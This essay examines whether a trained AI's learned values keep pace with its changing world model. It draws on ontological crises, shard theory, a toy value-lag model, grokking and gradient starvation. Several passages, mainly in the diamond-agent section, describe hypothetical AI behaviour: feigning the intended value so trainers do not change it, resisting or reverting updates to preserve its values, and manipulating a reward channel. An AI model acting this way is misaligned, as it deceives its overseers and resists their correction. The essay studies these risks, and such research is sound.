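# Do an AI's learned values keep pace with its learned picture of the world?

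## The worry about changing world models and the gradualist reply

An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of one picture of the world but the agent has adopted another, in which the goal no longer has a clear meaning. Its ontology is the set of concepts it uses to tell apart objects, properties and states of the world. People in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have argued about this problem since at least 2011. A useful system has to learn, and some of what it learns may show that the concepts in its goal were crude or mistaken.

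The worry first arose about agents whose programmers write the goal by hand. Most of today's prominent AI systems are instead trained, which means a process adjusts a neural network in a very large number of small steps. These steps shape both what the network predicts and what it tends to bring about. Some researchers infer that a trained system's values will keep up with its picture of the world as the picture improves, so no crisis will occur. This gradualist reply is plausible, and parts of it are surely right, but it rests on several assumptions that can fail independently.

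### A corridor with one place too many

A robot might model a corridor as four places, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It can step left or right, and its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The programmer wants it at the right end, so gives it a utility function, a table that assigns each state a number for its desirability. Place 4 gets 1 and the rest get 0. Then the robot learns that the corridor has five places and switches to a model with five states.

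The table has entries only for the states of the old model, so strictly speaking the robot now has no goal. It could reuse the old numbers. If it counts from the left, place 4 is one step short of the end, and the robot would stop there; if it counts from the right, the valued place is the end itself. A person sees at once which of these the programmer had in mind, because a person can guess why place 4 got its 1, but the table doesn't record the reason.

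Peter de Blanc (2011) used this corridor as his test case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He wrote that an agent that can upgrade or replace its ontology faces a crisis because its "original goal may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology", and that it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, uses the phrase more loosely, for whatever a human or artificial agent goes through when its model of reality changes. De Blanc's sense is narrower and easier to test, since a model can change a great deal without affecting anything the goal refers to.

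His repair is to translate. The utility function takes old states as its input, so he looked for a map $\phi$ that runs from the new ontology back to the old one. For each new state the map gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

$$U_1(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s).$$

To find $\phi$, a program searched for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the original model, and the expected sensor readings should agree too. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the long corridor matched the ends of the short one, the second place matched old place 2, the fourth matched old place 3, and the middle place split almost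 evenly between those two (0.503 to 0.496). The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as the programmer would want. The map also works for a graded goal. If the four old places had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and requires too much computation for large ontologies. More computing power would not remove a further limit, which is that the map depends only on the structure of the two models, meaning what leads to what and what the sensors show. Suppose an old medical model has a single state for "the patient is well", and the new one separates patients who are well from patients who only say they are. If both new states are structurally equally similar to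 the old one, $\phi$ gives them the same utility, regardless of what the programmer wanted.

De Blanc also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which do not change when its model does. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximize the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. He rejected the idea, arguing that reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that builders care about, and that an agent may seek to manipulate the proxy. Gradualists also use reward, but to shape the agent's goal during training, and that goal need not be reward itself.

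### How training gives a network values

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and patterns among these intermediate numbers come to stand for things such as an edge in a picture or the subject of a sentence. Researchers call such patterns features, or representations. Training changes the weights by gradient updates,

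$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, the loss $L$ measures how bad the network's output was on some batch of examples, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. The learned part of a system that represents and predicts its environment is its world model. It need not sit in a separate compartment from the rest.

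In reinforcement learning the training signal is a reward, a number that the environment or a human judge returns after the system acts. The simplest methods make an action more likely, in situations of that kind, in proportion to the reward that followed it. Many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation $s$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right].$$

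Here $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the future rewards, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a chess program's only reward is 1 for a win and $\gamma$ is close to 1, $V(s)$ is roughly its chance of winning from position $s$.

This technical use of "value" is much narrower than the ordinary one. People who ask about an AI's values usually mean whatever makes it favour some outcomes over others, and "learned values" are the learned computations that do this. They can include a value function, if the system uses it when choosing. In many designs, engineers use the value function only during training and then discard it, but the finished system still favours some outcomes.

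Another important difference is that a value function can be checked against the rewards the system receives. If its estimate is too high or too low, the error drives an update. Learned values have no such built-in check. They are right or wrong only relative to what someone intended the system to want, and reward reflects that intention only as well as the designers managed to specify it.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and others proposed in 2022, is an attempt to explain how such values form in people and trained networks. According to the theory, reward strengthens the computations that came just before it. When a small child tastes juice and finds it rewarding, the computations that led to the juice (such as noticing the pouch and reaching for it) become stronger in similar circumstances. With repetition they form a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active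 in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. One mind has many shards, and each favours certain plans. The juice shard favours plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and what the child does is a compromise among the plans its shards favour.

On this account, an agent does not seek reward by default, and the juice shard is about juice. This avoids de Blanc's objection to goals defined over a reward channel. It also ties values to the world model from the start, because a shard can favour a plan only in terms of concepts in the world model. But the account is imprecise as a theory of trained networks. Nearly everything a network learns through reinforcement learning counts as a computation that reward strengthened, and it is hard to derive from this when a shard will survive a change in the concepts it uses.

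### Where the reply comes from

The gradualist reply has mostly appeared in fragments, often as asides in discussions of other topics. An early example is a reader's comment on a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, dated 13 October 2011, that gave an informal typology of how an ontology crisis might turn out for an AI. The reader replied that such scenarios assume designers write a goal and a set of beliefs over one shared ontology, which they are unlikely ever to do. In realistic systems, the reader argued, the thing to worry about is value generalization, meaning how values formed in some situations extend to others. The reader added that value generalization matters long before any crisis, and that if it has gone well until then, it will very probably continue to go well.

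The same reader added a point that has received too little attention. An agent whose beliefs and goal are both expressed in one built-in ontology could never leave that ontology. It would either grow confused or model its new observations in the old terms. Its utility function would still be well defined and apply unchanged, but it might no longer correspond to the world in the way its designers intended. The hopeful prediction is an extrapolation with no mechanism behind it. Good generalization so far is evidence about the kinds of change a system has already been through, and an ontological crisis may be of another kind.

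*What's a good ontology?* (2015) comes closer to describing a mechanism. The essay treats a mind as a network of concepts, each with a value. Standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger", and the value of the situation depends on the values of the active concepts. The agent can also choose to change its ontology by removing a concept or adding one, probably a generalization or a combination of others. It first uses its present model to predict what it would do differently and what would result, then judges that prediction by its present values. Because the ontology changes by one concept at a time, the agent never has to translate its whole goal at once. Gradient training also proceeds in small steps, but it applies each update because it lowers the loss on the current examples, without checking the result against the system's current values.

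William Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), mentioned in passing the "physical indistinction between values and models within a neural network", referring to human minds. The idea is that the same connections hold both, so nobody could replace the model and leave the values unchanged. Gillis put more weight on the variety within a person. The self that fetches coffee in the morning differs from the self that walks about in the evening. A new view of the world reaches all these selves, some cope and others flounder, and the mind merges the results. He thought most people get through large changes of worldview this way.

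But his conclusion is close to the opposite of the gradualist one. He argues that minds of this kind survive because their values drift, and that if there is no other way to survive, any mind capable of science will be "unfixed and mobile in value-space". An AI devoted to making paperclips, the stock example of a harmful fixed goal, would have to drift to another goal before it could do the radical inquiry that would make it dangerous. The essay offers no experiment, and it relies on the large assumption that such minds can't survive any other way. But it does show that shared machinery, by itself, supports drift at least as readily as preservation.

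The most developed version of the gradualist reply appeared in a 2022 comment by someone working on shard theory. On this view, people and AIs each have a distribution over many ontologies rather than a single one, and use whichever suits the occasion. Learning quantum mechanics, for example, extends the distribution into a new region while the old region stays in use. Because this extension goes on throughout learning, the existing shards can usually handle it. The writer also described how values might extend into the new region. Someone choosing a charity finds that everyday rules against stealing and killing give little guidance, and so adopts a general moral principle. That principle also has consequences for everyday life, and where it conflicts with the older shards, they modify it, confine it to the new domain or reject it. This process resembles the veto in the 2015 essay, but works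 more like a negotiation. Whether anything like this happens inside a trained network is an empirical question. The writer presented the account as an explanation of human robustness and offered no separate test.

### The premises and what each has to bear

Put together, the pieces make an argument of this shape:

1. Training produces the system's values. No programmer writes them as a table over a fixed list of states.
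2. The values use the same internal representations as the world model.
3. Both change in small steps.
4. Training keeps correcting the values as the world model moves.
5. Therefore no step leaves the values without a meaning.

Gradualists usually want somewhat more than the last line states. They want co-adaptation, meaning that learned values change in ways that keep them working as the world model changes.

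De Blanc's robot lost its goal because a table can lack an entry. A network returns some output for any input it can take in, however odd the input and however much training has rearranged the features, so a trained system's values can hardly become undefined in his sense. If the conclusion is only that values stay defined, it is safe but rather empty, because they can still respond to the wrong things. Value lag is the gap between what a system's values respond to and what they would respond to if training had fully updated them to its present world model. A system with a large lag may act just as decisively as one with none, which makes this failure harder to spot than a robot standing idle.

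A shared representation, as in premise 2, is a set of internal features used for both prediction and evaluation. When training sharpens such a feature, the values automatically use the sharper version, but they also inherit any other change to it. Suppose training has led a conservation system to favour outcomes with more birds, and its bird feature later comes to respond to recorded birdsong as well. A value that follows the concept stays tied to the feature whatever the feature comes to cover, so it will favour loudspeakers playing birdsong in the woods. To keep the intended meaning and go on picking out live birds, the value would have to diverge from the feature. If anything, sharing alone makes it more likely that the value will follow the concept.

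Premise 3, on small steps, is true of ordinary gradient updates almost by construction. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and even one small change in the weights can abruptly change a decision if two plans had scored nearly the same. A model's outlook can also change without any update. Most language models in use have frozen weights, parameters that no longer change, but a single document from a user can still give such a model a new picture of its circumstances.

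The gradualist reply therefore depends mostly on corrective feedback, meaning reward or human judgment that pushes learned values back towards their target after the world model has changed. Enough of it will keep drift within limits, but without it the first three premises fit Gillis's conclusion as well as they fit the gradualists'. Correcting a value function is easy, since the error shows up when the reward arrives, and some of the reply's appeal may come from sliding between the two senses of "value". For values in the ordinary sense, somebody has to keep giving feedback after the change, in situations where the old and new concepts apply differently, and has to be able to tell the difference.

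Correction is hardest when the judges know less than the system they judge. Reinforcement-learning agents in a changing environment provide a simpler test of correction, because reward may continue or stop after the change. Language models can provide evidence about whether values and world model really move together. Researchers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further, on new facts or a narrow task and then check whether its other behavior changes. When a model revises its picture of the world within a conversation, its weights are frozen, so neither small updates nor correction can act on its values.

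A proposal for training an agent to want diamonds depends on the first two premises, since training has to attach a value to the right concept and the value has to stay there while the agent learns more. The main evidence for the conclusion comes from people who learn quantum mechanics or leave a religion. Its hardest test is probably a valued concept that splits in two or is replaced by another. Shared representation and small steps are easiest to examine in a network small enough to calculate by hand, where training moves one valued concept and nothing else happens.

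## A small network in which one valued concept moves

The following network is invented for illustration. It describes each situation with two numbers, so a situation is a point on a plane, and a direction in the plane can stand for a property. Suppose the network belongs to the conservation system that training has led to favour outcomes with more birds. One direction, $f$, represents the number of live birds. The value head, the part of the network that scores situations, has its own direction, $h$. It gives a situation $x$ the score $h \cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ lies along $h$. Both directions have length 1. If the angle between them is $e$, a situation with $s$ birds and nothing else scores $s \cos e$. At the start $e = 0$, so the score is the number of birds.

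Each training step then has two halves. Training on prediction improves the representation and turns $f$ by an angle $d$. The feature still codes live birds, but in a slightly different direction, and the head has stayed where it was. Next comes corrective feedback, for example people's ratings of some outcomes, which turns the head towards the feature and removes a fraction $k$ of the angle between them:

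$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)(e_t + d).$$

With $d = 1$ degree and $k = 0.2$, the angle is 0.8 degrees after the first step, then 1.44, then 1.95. It grows more and more slowly, because prediction training adds the same degree each time while feedback removes a fifth of a growing total. Growth stops when the two balance, so that $e_{t+1} = e_t = e^*$. Solving for $e^*$ gives

$$e^* = \frac{d(1-k)}{k}.$$

This is the value lag at which the network settles. Here it is 4 degrees.

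### Smaller steps, same lag

If both parts of the step are smaller, with $d = 0.1$ degree and $k = 0.02$, the settled lag is 4.9 degrees, slightly worse than before. The difference depends on when the angle is measured, since just before each correction it is $d/k$, or 5 degrees, in both cases. Reducing $d$ and $k$ further in the same proportion brings the lag after correction closer to 5 degrees, not zero. This matters in practice because a single learning rate often scales both changes, so lowering it does not change their ratio. The lag shrinks if the concept moves less while $k$ stays the same. With $d = 0.1$ and $k = 0.2$, it is 0.4 degrees.

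Without correction, the angle never reaches a balance. If $d = 1$ and $k = 0$, it reaches 90 degrees after 90 steps, and the head no longer responds to birds. After that the score turns negative, and the system prefers outcomes with fewer birds. Steps a tenth as large would postpone this to step 900. Small steps alone therefore do not protect values, because the outcome depends on the ratio of concept change to correction.

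The formula holds for small angles. An ordinary gradient step would move the head in a straight line towards the right direction rather than through an arc, but at small angles the two paths nearly coincide. The straight-line calculation gives 3.99 and 4.89 degrees. With straight-line steps, the head follows a rule that forecasters use to track a changing quantity. Weisstein, in *Exponential Smoothing*, writes this rule as a weighted average of the newest observation and the previous estimate. The University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory* shows that such an estimate lags behind a trend, and lags further when the newest observation has a small weight.

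A large weight also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose each round of ratings is right on average but has a random error of about 10 degrees. At $k = 0.2$, the head then jitters by about 3.3 degrees. Raising $k$ to 0.9 cuts the lag from 4 degrees to 0.1 but raises the jitter to 9, so designers can't get rid of the error just by raising $k$.

The model also makes the pessimistic assumption that the feature turns the same way at every step. If each 1-degree turn went left or right at random, $k = 0.2$ would leave a typical lag of 1.3 degrees. Making both the turns and $k$ ten times smaller would reduce the lag to 0.5 degrees, because random turns partly cancel. But learning usually has a direction. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) compared feature directions at intermediate stages of training Pythia-410m, a small language model, with their final directions. It found that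 they aligned in phases, which looks more like a trend than random movement.

### What a lag of four degrees costs

When $e$ is 4 degrees, $\cos e$ is 0.998, so birds still get almost their full score. The head's output also rises with whatever the network represents at right angles to birds, on the side where the head trails. Suppose this is the loudness of recorded birdsong. Each unit of loudness then adds $\sin e$, or 0.07, to the score, so fifteen units with no bird present score 1.05, more than the 0.998 for one live bird.

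As long as recordings are rare and quiet, nobody would notice the 4-degree lag. But a system that searches widely for high-scoring plans may find ones that use the loudspeakers. Whether 4 degrees is a small lag therefore depends on what options the system has, and a system with a better world model will usually have more.

This lag is hard to correct. If the rated outcomes differ only in how many birds they contain, the same numbers give a shortfall of about 0.2 percent in the score, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Ratings turn the head back only when some of the outcomes also differ in recorded song. So $k$ depends on which cases the judges happen to see and is not a fixed property of a training method. For an unfamiliar distinction, it may be close to zero even when feedback is plentiful.

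### Drifting codes in mice and in a simulation

Neuroscientists have studied something close to this set-up. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings of hundreds of cells in the cortex of mice that ran the same virtual maze for weeks. The mice's behaviour stayed roughly the same, but the cells active at a given place kept changing. The researchers fitted a linear decoder, a weighted sum of cell activity much like the value head, to one day's recordings to estimate a mouse's position, speed or heading. The decoder did worse on days further from the one it was fitted to.

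They then let the weights change. Changes of about 12 to 25 percent per session were enough to bring the decoder close to one fitted from scratch each day. A simple learning rule that corrected the weights after each error could also keep up, and its error fell as its rate of change rose, roughly in line with the lag formula. But the researchers supplied the mouse's true position as the target throughout, so this is strong evidence that a readout can follow a moving code when it keeps receiving the right answer.

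*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a similar comparison in a simulated neural network. While noisy training continued, the internal features drifted, but the readout weights kept realigning with them and performance held. When the researchers froze the readout and let the features drift at random with no learning signal, performance fell considerably. The second condition removed both the realignment and the learning signal's limits on how the features could drift, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the frozen readout.

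Every piece of text a language model trains on supplies a target for its predictions. The model has a row of output weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a token's score depends on how well its row matches the model's internal state. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each training example pulls the correct token's row towards that state and pushes the other rows away. The text supplies no target for a separate value head, which can fall behind while the same network's predictions stay excellent.

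### When the feedback itself is off

So far the ratings have pointed in the right direction, at least on average. Suppose instead that the judges rate a forest from the car park, partly by what they hear. Their ratings now point 20 degrees away from live birds, towards recorded song. If the feature stops moving, the head settles at exactly 20 degrees. Measured against the judges' ratings, its error is zero, but three units of recorded song now score higher than a live bird. If the feature keeps turning as before, with $d = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, the ordinary lag adds 4 degrees, for a total of 24. If the ratings were off by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, the total would be 16.

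No value of $k$ removes the 20-degree error, and stronger correction can make things worse for a while. If a head starts out right and its feature stays still, ten steps at $k = 0.2$ move it 17.9 degrees towards the wrong target, while ten steps at $k = 0.02$ move it only 3.7. The more weakly corrected head stays closer to what its designers meant. So a gradualist who responds to the first calculation by asking for more feedback must also argue that the feedback will stay directed at the right target as the system's concepts change.

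### Small updates and abrupt changes

The gradualist reply also depends on small updates having small effects, which is often false for choices. Suppose the conservation system has two plans to choose from. Plan A yields 100 birds and no recordings, while plan B yields 95 birds and 70 units of recorded song. The system picks different plans under the two settings from the first calculation, even though those settings looked almost equivalent. At a lag of 4 degrees, A scores 99.8 and B scores 99.7, so the system picks A. At 4.9 degrees, A scores 99.6 and B scores 100.6, so it picks B.

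The flip depends on the system always taking the top score. Many agents choose at random, with probabilities that rise with the score, and a number called the temperature sets how much the scores matter. At a temperature of 10 points, the probability of plan A falls only from 50.3 to 47.5 percent. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound, which shows that two such agents choose similarly when their value estimates differ little relative to the temperature. The paper addresses agreement between separate training runs, but the bound applies equally to one agent before and after an update.

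Flips are common among agents that do take the top score. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied programs that learn Atari games by estimating the value of each possible move. In a typical run, the preferred move changed in about 10 percent of all states after a single update. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Even after performance levelled off, the preferred move still changed in about 5 percent of states per update.

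Close scores explain part of this, since an algorithm that widened the gaps between moves' scores substantially reduced the flips. Replacing deep learning with a linear readout reduced them dramatically, which suggests that choices can change more abruptly in a deep network than in the small network above, whose head is linear. The programs still played well, though, and Schaul and colleagues argue that the flips helped them by making them try more things. A change in choice also doesn't necessarily mean a change in value. However, *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) cites a 2024 result that changes in value estimates and changes in choices can amplify each other and destabilize training.

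Grokking is a different kind of abrupt change, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often rather suddenly, begins to handle new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues reported it in *Grokking* (January 2022). They trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

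The rise took hundreds of thousands of updates, none of which had a large effect, though it looks sudden on a chart with a compressed time axis. Grokking is a problem for the gradualist because the training score had been nearly perfect all along, so somebody who watched only that score would have had no warning that the network's answers outside the training data were about to change.

Smaller steps would not remove the effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a simple model of it under gradient flow, the limit in which steps become infinitely small. Each example in the model has one weak feature that always gives the right answer and hundreds of irrelevant ones that match the training answers by chance. The weights on the irrelevant features adjust quickly and fit most of the training set. The weight on the useful feature is a product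 of two parameters, so it grows in proportion to its own size and starts very slowly. Accuracy on new examples depends on the ratio of the useful weight to the overall size of the irrelevant ones, and it can stay low long after training accuracy is high. The delay comes from the difference between these two learning speeds, and smaller steps slow both equally. In this model, the effect does not require weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that earlier explanations often invoked, and too much weight decay keeps the useful feature from becoming dominant.

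It is less clear how far this carries over to large models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They found that the model improved on different groups of test questions at different times, in each case after the loss on related training text had flattened, but they found no moment at which the whole model grokked. They grouped the questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, which probably makes each improvement look sharper than it was. Ten checkpoints are also too few to show how sudden a change is.

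Researchers also disagree about what grokking is. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) finds no unified explanation so far, and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that a sharp reorganization doesn't by itself establish a phase transition like the freezing of water. Some of the suddenness may come from the measure, since a score that counts answers only as right or wrong can jump while the underlying quantity changes smoothly (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). But an agent that takes the top-scoring plan has such a threshold in how it acts, so a smooth change in the scores can suddenly change its behavior.

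Grokking is a change in a network's abilities rather than its values. Evidence for equally abrupt changes in values is weaker. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied language models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, and found no reproducible jump in their representations that predicted the onset. Grokking is indirectly relevant because a network's concepts may change in bursts, in which case $d$ is not constant.

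In the small network, with $k = 0.2$, a feature that turns 30 degrees over 300 steps leaves a lag of 0.4 degrees. If it makes the same turn in ten steps, the lag reaches 10.7 degrees and takes another 15 steps of correction to fall below 0.4. The system can therefore recover from a short burst of change if feedback continues and it does nothing irreversible in the meantime. If feedback ends with the burst, the lag stays at 10.7 degrees.

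### Features the model leaves out

The illustration has only two dimensions. In a large network, a feature can move in many ways that don't affect the head, and a readout that draws on many features can still work when some of them change. Rule and colleagues found that a single fixed decoder, fitted to many days of recordings together, did only somewhat worse than decoders fitted to each day separately, and better than it would have done under purely random drift. Real concept change may therefore do less damage per degree than the illustration suggests.

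The model also keeps the same feature throughout, whereas in real training features appear, fade and merge. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a method for following features that emerge or consolidate during language model training. When a new feature appears, the head has no settled response to it, and $e$ doesn't describe the problem. When a valued concept splits in two, there are two angles, and someone has to decide which should be small.

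Finally, in the model only prediction moves the feature, and the value head follows. In many real networks the value head's error also shapes the representation, so the feature moves partly towards the head. This would reduce the lag, and it is probably the best argument for the gradualist that the calculation omits. But when the head's training target is biased, the same error can distort the concept of a bird as well as the value placed on it. Reinforcement-learning agents show how much this matters, because some train the representation and the value head together and others train them separately.

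## Training an agent to want diamonds

The conservation network started with its value already attached to the right concept. In 2022 Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind shard theory, described how training might attach a value to a concept and keep it there while the agent becomes far more intelligent. His example is an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Diamonds are a simpler target than human welfare, so he could set aside the question of what people should want and ask whether training can aim an AI at anything. For the same reason, he counted the story as a success even if the AI killed everyone along the way. He stressed that he had made up the details and thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive by another route. But the story goes further than most versions of the gradualist reply, because it includes a mechanism meant to keep a value in place while the world model grows.

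### From prediction to a diamond shard

Training begins with self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts some parts of its data from other parts. Turner assumed that a large network trained this way on text, images and other material would acquire many human-like concepts, including one for diamonds, especially if diamonds appeared in the data more often than usual. Next, the network learns to act by imitating recorded people in a simulated world, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. Engineers then transfer these skills to a real robot.

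The robot first receives reward at this stage, for going near diamonds. Turner expected the resulting updates to build on the concepts and skills the network already has. A small change in the weights could produce a rule like "if there is a diamond, approach it", because the rule only needs to link an existing concept to an existing skill. Self-supervised learning continues during this stage.

Many other rules would earn the same reward, such as approaching gems, shiny things or objects in general. The trainers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching them. If they can inspect the network's features, they can pick cases in which only the diamond feature separates reward from penalty. Turner wanted this done early, before the agent knows anything about its own training. A more sophisticated agent that valued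 shiny objects might approach only diamonds for a while, to stop the trainers from changing its values. He thought occasional mistaken rewards would do little harm, though systematic mistakes by the trainers are a harder problem.

The tasks then get harder. The agent starts by walking to a diamond and later has to win simulated chess games and solve mazes in the real world, and each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner also included gambles that penalise the agent for choosing two certain diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five, which pushes it towards getting as many as it can on average. By the end the agent has other shards too, including one for power, since power helps with most tasks, and weaker ones for games, reward and human approval. Turner expected the diamond shard to be the strongest because a diamond was present at every reward.

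### How the old concept is supposed to survive

During this period, prediction training keeps adding concepts, some perhaps unlike any that people use. Turner gave a reason to expect that none of these will replace the diamond concept as the basis for the agent's actions. The agent solves a new maze partly because it predicts a diamond at the end, so the reward strengthens the computations that used the diamond concept. Because these computations already get the reward, a newer concept has little left to improve and receives little gradient. In Turner's terms, the old concept "gradient starves" newer ones. He claims only that newer concepts won't become the sole basis for what the agent does, so they may still influence it.

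*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term gradient starvation. The paper studies networks that sort examples into two classes and are trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for such tasks. On each example, this loss pushes the network's score in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. The push is 0.5 when the network is 50 percent sure of the right answer and 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure. Once the network has become confident by using one feature, training does almost nothing to make it use a second feature of the same examples, even if the second is just as informative.

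The paper proves a bound on how much the network can learn about the second feature. Suppose that every example of a class has a common feature and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also have a rare one. Let $O_{\text{common}}$ be the odds that the network gives to the right class when it sees only the common feature, at the moment training stops, and $O_{\text{rare}}$ the odds when it sees only the rare one. Under some assumptions about the starting weights,

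$$O_{\text{rare}} \le O_{\text{common}}^{\,\lambda}.$$

If the network is 99 percent sure on the common feature, its odds are 99 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its odds on the rare feature are then at most 1.6 to 1, or 61 percent confidence, even though that feature never appears in the other class.

This result supports part of Turner's argument. It concerns classification, but simple reward training has the same property. If approaching earns 1 and staying away earns 0, an agent that approaches with probability $\pi$ gets an average push toward approaching of $\pi(1-\pi)$, which falls from 0.25 at $\pi = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $\pi = 0.99$. The diamond concept resembles the common feature, and a new concept that is active in only a tenth of the rewarded situations resembles the rare one.

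The bound does not protect against a new concept that is active at every reward. For such a concept $\lambda = 1$, and its odds can be as high as those of the common feature. "Whatever people take to be a diamond" would be one example. It is also more dangerous than a rare concept, because the rewards do not distinguish it from the concept the trainers had in mind.

Timing also matters, because both features are present from the start in the proof, while Turner's diamond concept forms earlier than its competitors. Suppose that a network's score is the sum of two weights, one for each of two concepts, and that each concept, once present, is fully active in every example. With cross-entropy and a learning rate of 0.1, the first concept alone brings the network to 99 percent confidence in about 1,000 updates. If the second concept appears then, the network takes another 4,500 updates to reach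 99.9 percent, at which point the second concept contributes only a sixth of the score.

But many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In this example, it shrinks the gap between the two weights by the same proportion at every update until they are equal. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gap halves about every 7,000 updates. If the new concept is twice as active as the old one, it eventually supplies four-fifths of the score, and the old concept's head start only delays this.

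*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses training with such a penalty in more detail. It defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second, and it proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled. The loss it analyses has a single minimum, so the final result depends on the strength of the features and not on which came first. The proof assumes an extremely wide network whose features hardly change during training, whereas Turner needs a result about features that appear or change. In a real network, the feature learned first might keep its advantage for much longer than this theory implies, but neither paper tests that.

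Experiments show that gradient starvation can protect the wrong feature. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened pictures of dogs, darkened pictures of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2 percent of the originals, which is worse than guessing. In *Gradient Starvation*, a network that judged whether celebrities had blond or dark hair was right 94.6 percent of the time overall but only 40.4 percent for blond men, who made up less than 1 percent of the training pictures. If the robot's first shard attached to glitter, starvation would keep the diamond concept from displacing it. Starvation therefore helps only if Turner's early contrast cases have already attached the shard to diamonds.

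The protection also depends on how engineers train the system. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalizing large outputs so that the network keeps learning weaker features. In one test, the colour of the digits usually predicted the right answer in training but the wrong one afterwards. The penalty raised accuracy on the later digits from 23.7 to 68.4 percent. Engineers who want a system to generalize better may well choose such a method, which would weaken the mechanism Turner relies on.

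Starvation poses another difficulty for the gradualist reply, because it preserves a value by stopping it from moving to newer concepts, which is close to the opposite of co-adaptation. Suppose the agent learns to distinguish diamonds from an imitation that it used to confuse with them. The better concept gets little gradient as long as the old one earns the reward, which leads to value lag. Trainers can restore the gradient by penalizing the agent when it approaches the imitation, but only if they know the imitation exists.

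Harder tasks also restore the gradient. An agent that often fails in a new kind of maze learns a lot from each success, and any concept that helped gets credit. Turner's mechanism is therefore probably weakest when the agent is learning most.

### A value with no exact definition

A programmer who wrote the diamond goal by hand would have to decide how pure a diamond must be and which arrangements of atoms count. Turner thought his agent could do without such a definition, and pointed out that some people come to want diamonds without ever settling on one. In his story, the more strongly a predicted outcome activates the diamond concept, the more the shard favours the plan that leads to it. Typical diamonds activate the concept strongly, so the agent steers towards those, and doubtful cases matter little. If the same shard still guides the agent when the agent is much smarter, the agent should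 still steer towards typical diamonds.

This deals with the worry that the goal might be undefined, but it leaves open what the concept will respond to later. Learning atomic physics, for example, might split the concept, although Turner hoped that diamonds are a natural enough category for people and AI systems to share. A graded value also seems to give the agent a reason to look for whatever activates the concept most, even if it isn't a diamond.

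Turner's answer was that people don't treat their own values this way. Someone who likes spending time with friends could search for the plan their future self would rate highest as time with friends. But they can foresee that this would probably leave them daydreaming alone, and they reject it because they want to see their friends. The reply works when the agent's world model correctly predicts that the outcome will contain no diamonds. If the agent's concept of a diamond has come to include things that aren't diamonds, the agent will predict plenty of diamonds and have no reason to object.

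### When the agent learns what it is

Later in the story the agent begins to model itself, because its own decisions help predict what it will observe. If it decides to open a door, for example, it can expect to see the next room. It learns which of its shards are active in which situations and how updates change them. An agent that mainly values diamonds would then reject a plan it expects to weaken that value, since the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. It might try out updates on copies of itself, or go back to an earlier version after a harmful one. Finally its shards reach a bargain, which Turner called a values handshake, and the agent adopts a single, stable utility function.

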